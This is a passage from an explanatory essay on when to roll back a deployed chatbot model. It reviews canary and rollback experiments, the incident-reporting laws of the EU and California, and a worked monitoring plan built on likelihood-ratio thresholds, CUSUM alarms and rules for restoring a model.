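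When retraining took few resources, removing the canary (trial) stage raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one, and left it unchanged on the last, which had no real change to respond to. Removing the canary also removes rollback, because this controller can roll back only a model that is still in its trial. The trial had rejected many retrained models that would have been improvements. On the forest-cover streams, for example, the controller retrained about 60 times per run with the canary and 99 without it.

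The rollback stage also failed at the job it was designed for. In one test, the researchers corrupted the input data subtly enough to get past the controller's data checks. After the corruption began, the controller rolled back at least one model in 22 of 30 runs, but it still made about 26,000 fewer correct predictions than a policy that retrained whenever the detector went off.

These results don't justify dropping the canary stage for a chatbot. In the study, the old model is already getting worse when its replacement arrives, so every delay lowers accuracy. A chatbot's old model is acceptable, but its replacement may not be. The study also counts all errors equally, whereas a canary for a language model is mainly meant to limit rare but very harmful errors. The rollback rule could also be improved. It repeatedly compares the two models' accuracy without correcting for the number of comparisons,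 and the study lists alpha spending or a confidence sequence as an alternative.

A follow-up experiment bears more directly on when to restore a model. After a rollback caused by corrupted data, one version of the controller waited a fixed 5,000 steps before it could retrain, while the other waited only until the data were clean. When a genuine change in the data came soon afterwards, the fixed wait was still preventing retraining in all 30 runs, but the other version was free to retrain in every run. That version was 4.5 percentage points more accurate over the whole stream. The researchers built this stream to produce such a difference after their planned test had found none, so the size of the gain means little. The experiment still shows how a fixed waiting period can block a response when conditions have already changed.

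Rollbacks can also fail. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) upgraded the skills of a simulated robot arm, then disturbed it with sensor noise, slow motors or unfamiliar object positions. Rollback returned the arm to a safe working state in 79.6% of 240 attempts. They had checked before each upgrade that recovery would still be possible, and they estimate that the rate would have been 58.3% without this check. They derived that estimate from the full system's records, without rerunning the experiment.

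If the chatbot's rollback has an 80% success rate and a failed rollback leaves all the extra harm in place, the one-shot threshold rises only from 0.10 to 0.125. More importantly, the company needs a second option, such as a pause, and should rehearse the rollback in advance. Restoring a chatbot's weights is probably more reliable than recovering a robot arm in mid-task, but saved memories, tools and customers' software may depend on the new version.

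None of these experiments closely resembles the running example. Drift2Act's 20% limit is 50,000 times the failure rate that would justify rolling back the chatbot. In the streaming study, the correct answer to every prediction arrives after a known delay, but many serious chatbot failures are never labeled. The robot experiments used faults that the researchers designed. There appears to be no published test of an automatic rollback rule on rare, severe failures of a deployed language model.

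### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from 2 days for disrupted infrastructure to 10 days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

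The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers of these systems will have to correct, disable, withdraw or recall any that do not comply. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with its weights, and harm from catastrophic risks, which the law defines as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This definition is narrow enough that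 most of the failures in the running example would not qualify. The law requires large developers to publish how they respond to such incidents, but it doesn't require a rollback.

A second Californian law, SB 243, also took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure to prevent their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

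None of these laws specifies how strong the statistical evidence of a raised failure rate must be to require action. Their numerical thresholds cover only how much harm an incident must do or how soon a company must report it. A company could therefore report every serious incident on time and never check whether incidents had become more common.

Since May 2021, EU law has required medical device manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in less serious incidents, and to state in advance which method they will use to detect it. Manufacturers choose the method and the threshold themselves. The same requirement would suit general-purpose AI, because a single threshold for every product would make little sense, but outsiders can't check a threshold that isn't disclosed.

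### A monitoring plan for the chatbot

The plan below applies the methods from the earlier sections to the running example and uses its invented costs. Nobody has tested this combination on a deployed model.

Before launch, the company has its current judge and reviewers classify the last 125 days of the old model's conversations. At 2 failures a day, this gives about 250 failures, enough to treat the baseline rate as known. The company also rehearses the rollback, names the people who can order each action at any hour, and publishes the whole plan.

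For the first week, a random 10% of users get the new model. The share then rises to 50%, and everyone else stays on the old model as a concurrent control. Both groups see the same interface, and the same judge reads their conversations. The company records each failure under the date of its conversation and counts repeated failures from one user or one attack only once.

The alarm statistic is the likelihood ratio for a doubled failure rate. It starts at 1 and is updated with each reported failure. In the first week, as in the earlier 10% rollout, a failure of the new model multiplies it by 1.82 and a failure of the old model multiplies it by 0.91. Once the groups are equal in size, the multipliers are 1.33 and 0.67.

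The next table shows what happens at each threshold. The probabilities assume a 5% prior chance that the failure rate has doubled, and the days assume that failures arrive at their average rates.

| Likelihood ratio | Probability that the rate has doubled | Chance that an acceptable model ever gets there | Day reached if the rate has doubled | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | at most 50% | 9 | Investigate, and change the system prompt if that might help |
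| 5 | 21% | at most 20% | 14 | Block the feature with the most failures |
| 20 | 51% | at most 5% | 22 | Roll back for up to 10 days |

The second and third thresholds follow roughly from the costs. If the company can reverse either action within 10 days, the earlier calculation with waiting gives a threshold of 0.41 for a rollback and about 0.18 for blocking the feature. The plan uses a stricter threshold for the rollback so that an acceptable model has at most a 5% chance of being rolled back. A company that cared only about costs would probably set both thresholds lower, because a partial rollout produces evidence more slowly than the full launch assumed in the calculation.

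Three weeks is a long time to wait for a rollback, and a model with twice the baseline rate would cause about 16 extra serious failures by then if the company did not restrict it first. The wait is this long because the rule does not require the company to trust the baseline. A model with ten times the baseline rate would reach the rollback threshold on the third day, while it still had only 10% of traffic. Once the company blocks a feature on the new model, it must also leave that feature's failures out of the old model's count. Evidence then builds up more slowly, but the model also does less harm.

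Some events should bypass the table. If the model contributes to a catastrophe, such as the shutdown of a hospital network, the company pauses the model immediately and investigates afterwards. Legal reporting deadlines also apply regardless of the table, so the company reports a death or serious injury on time even if the likelihood ratio is below 1.

If the ratio falls to 0.1, the company gives the new model to everyone. A model with a doubled failure rate has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching this point, and an acceptable one takes about 24 days to reach it. From then on, the company keeps the old model ready to use and runs the earlier CUSUM with a threshold of 5.21, which gives about one false alarm a year.

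A CUSUM alarm could mean that the model has changed, that users have found a new attack or that the judge has become stricter. The company therefore blocks the affected feature first and moves half the traffic back to the old model. If both models now fail twice as often, a rollback won't help. To check the judge, the company runs it every week on the same 100 known failures and on a fixed set of harmless conversations. It also tracks billing complaints as a negative control.

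If the chatbot receives regular updates, the company should compare each one with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor. Lonkar recommends this because small losses add up. Ten updates that each raise the failure rate by 5% would together raise it by 63%, yet each would probably pass the test for a doubled rate.

After a rollback, the company spends up to 10 days finding out what went wrong. If many of the reports were false or the comparison was biased, it recalculates the likelihood ratio and restores the model if the ratio is below 5. It permanently withdraws that version if the corrected evidence and any late reports raise the probability of a doubled rate above 0.86, the earlier threshold for a permanent rollback.

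In between, the company restores the model only after a repair that meets three conditions:

1. The company can explain the failures and has fixed their cause. A quiet period is not enough, as Waymo's four months showed.
2. The repaired model passes repeated replays of the recorded failures, and also of similar cases that its developers did not see while they were working on the repair. Lonkar makes the same demand of agent updates, because a test that has guided a change no longer gives independent evidence about it.
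3. The model starts again at 10% of traffic, with a new likelihood ratio and a higher prior probability that it is bad.

The prior for the restored model should reflect what the company learned the first time. If the probability of a doubled rate was 51% at the rollback and the repair has an 80% chance of having worked, the new prior is about 10% instead of 5%. A second rollback then requires a likelihood ratio of only 9, compared with 20 for the first. This gives an acceptable model up to an 11% chance of being rolled back needlessly, but the company has more reason to suspect the restored model than it had to suspect the original.
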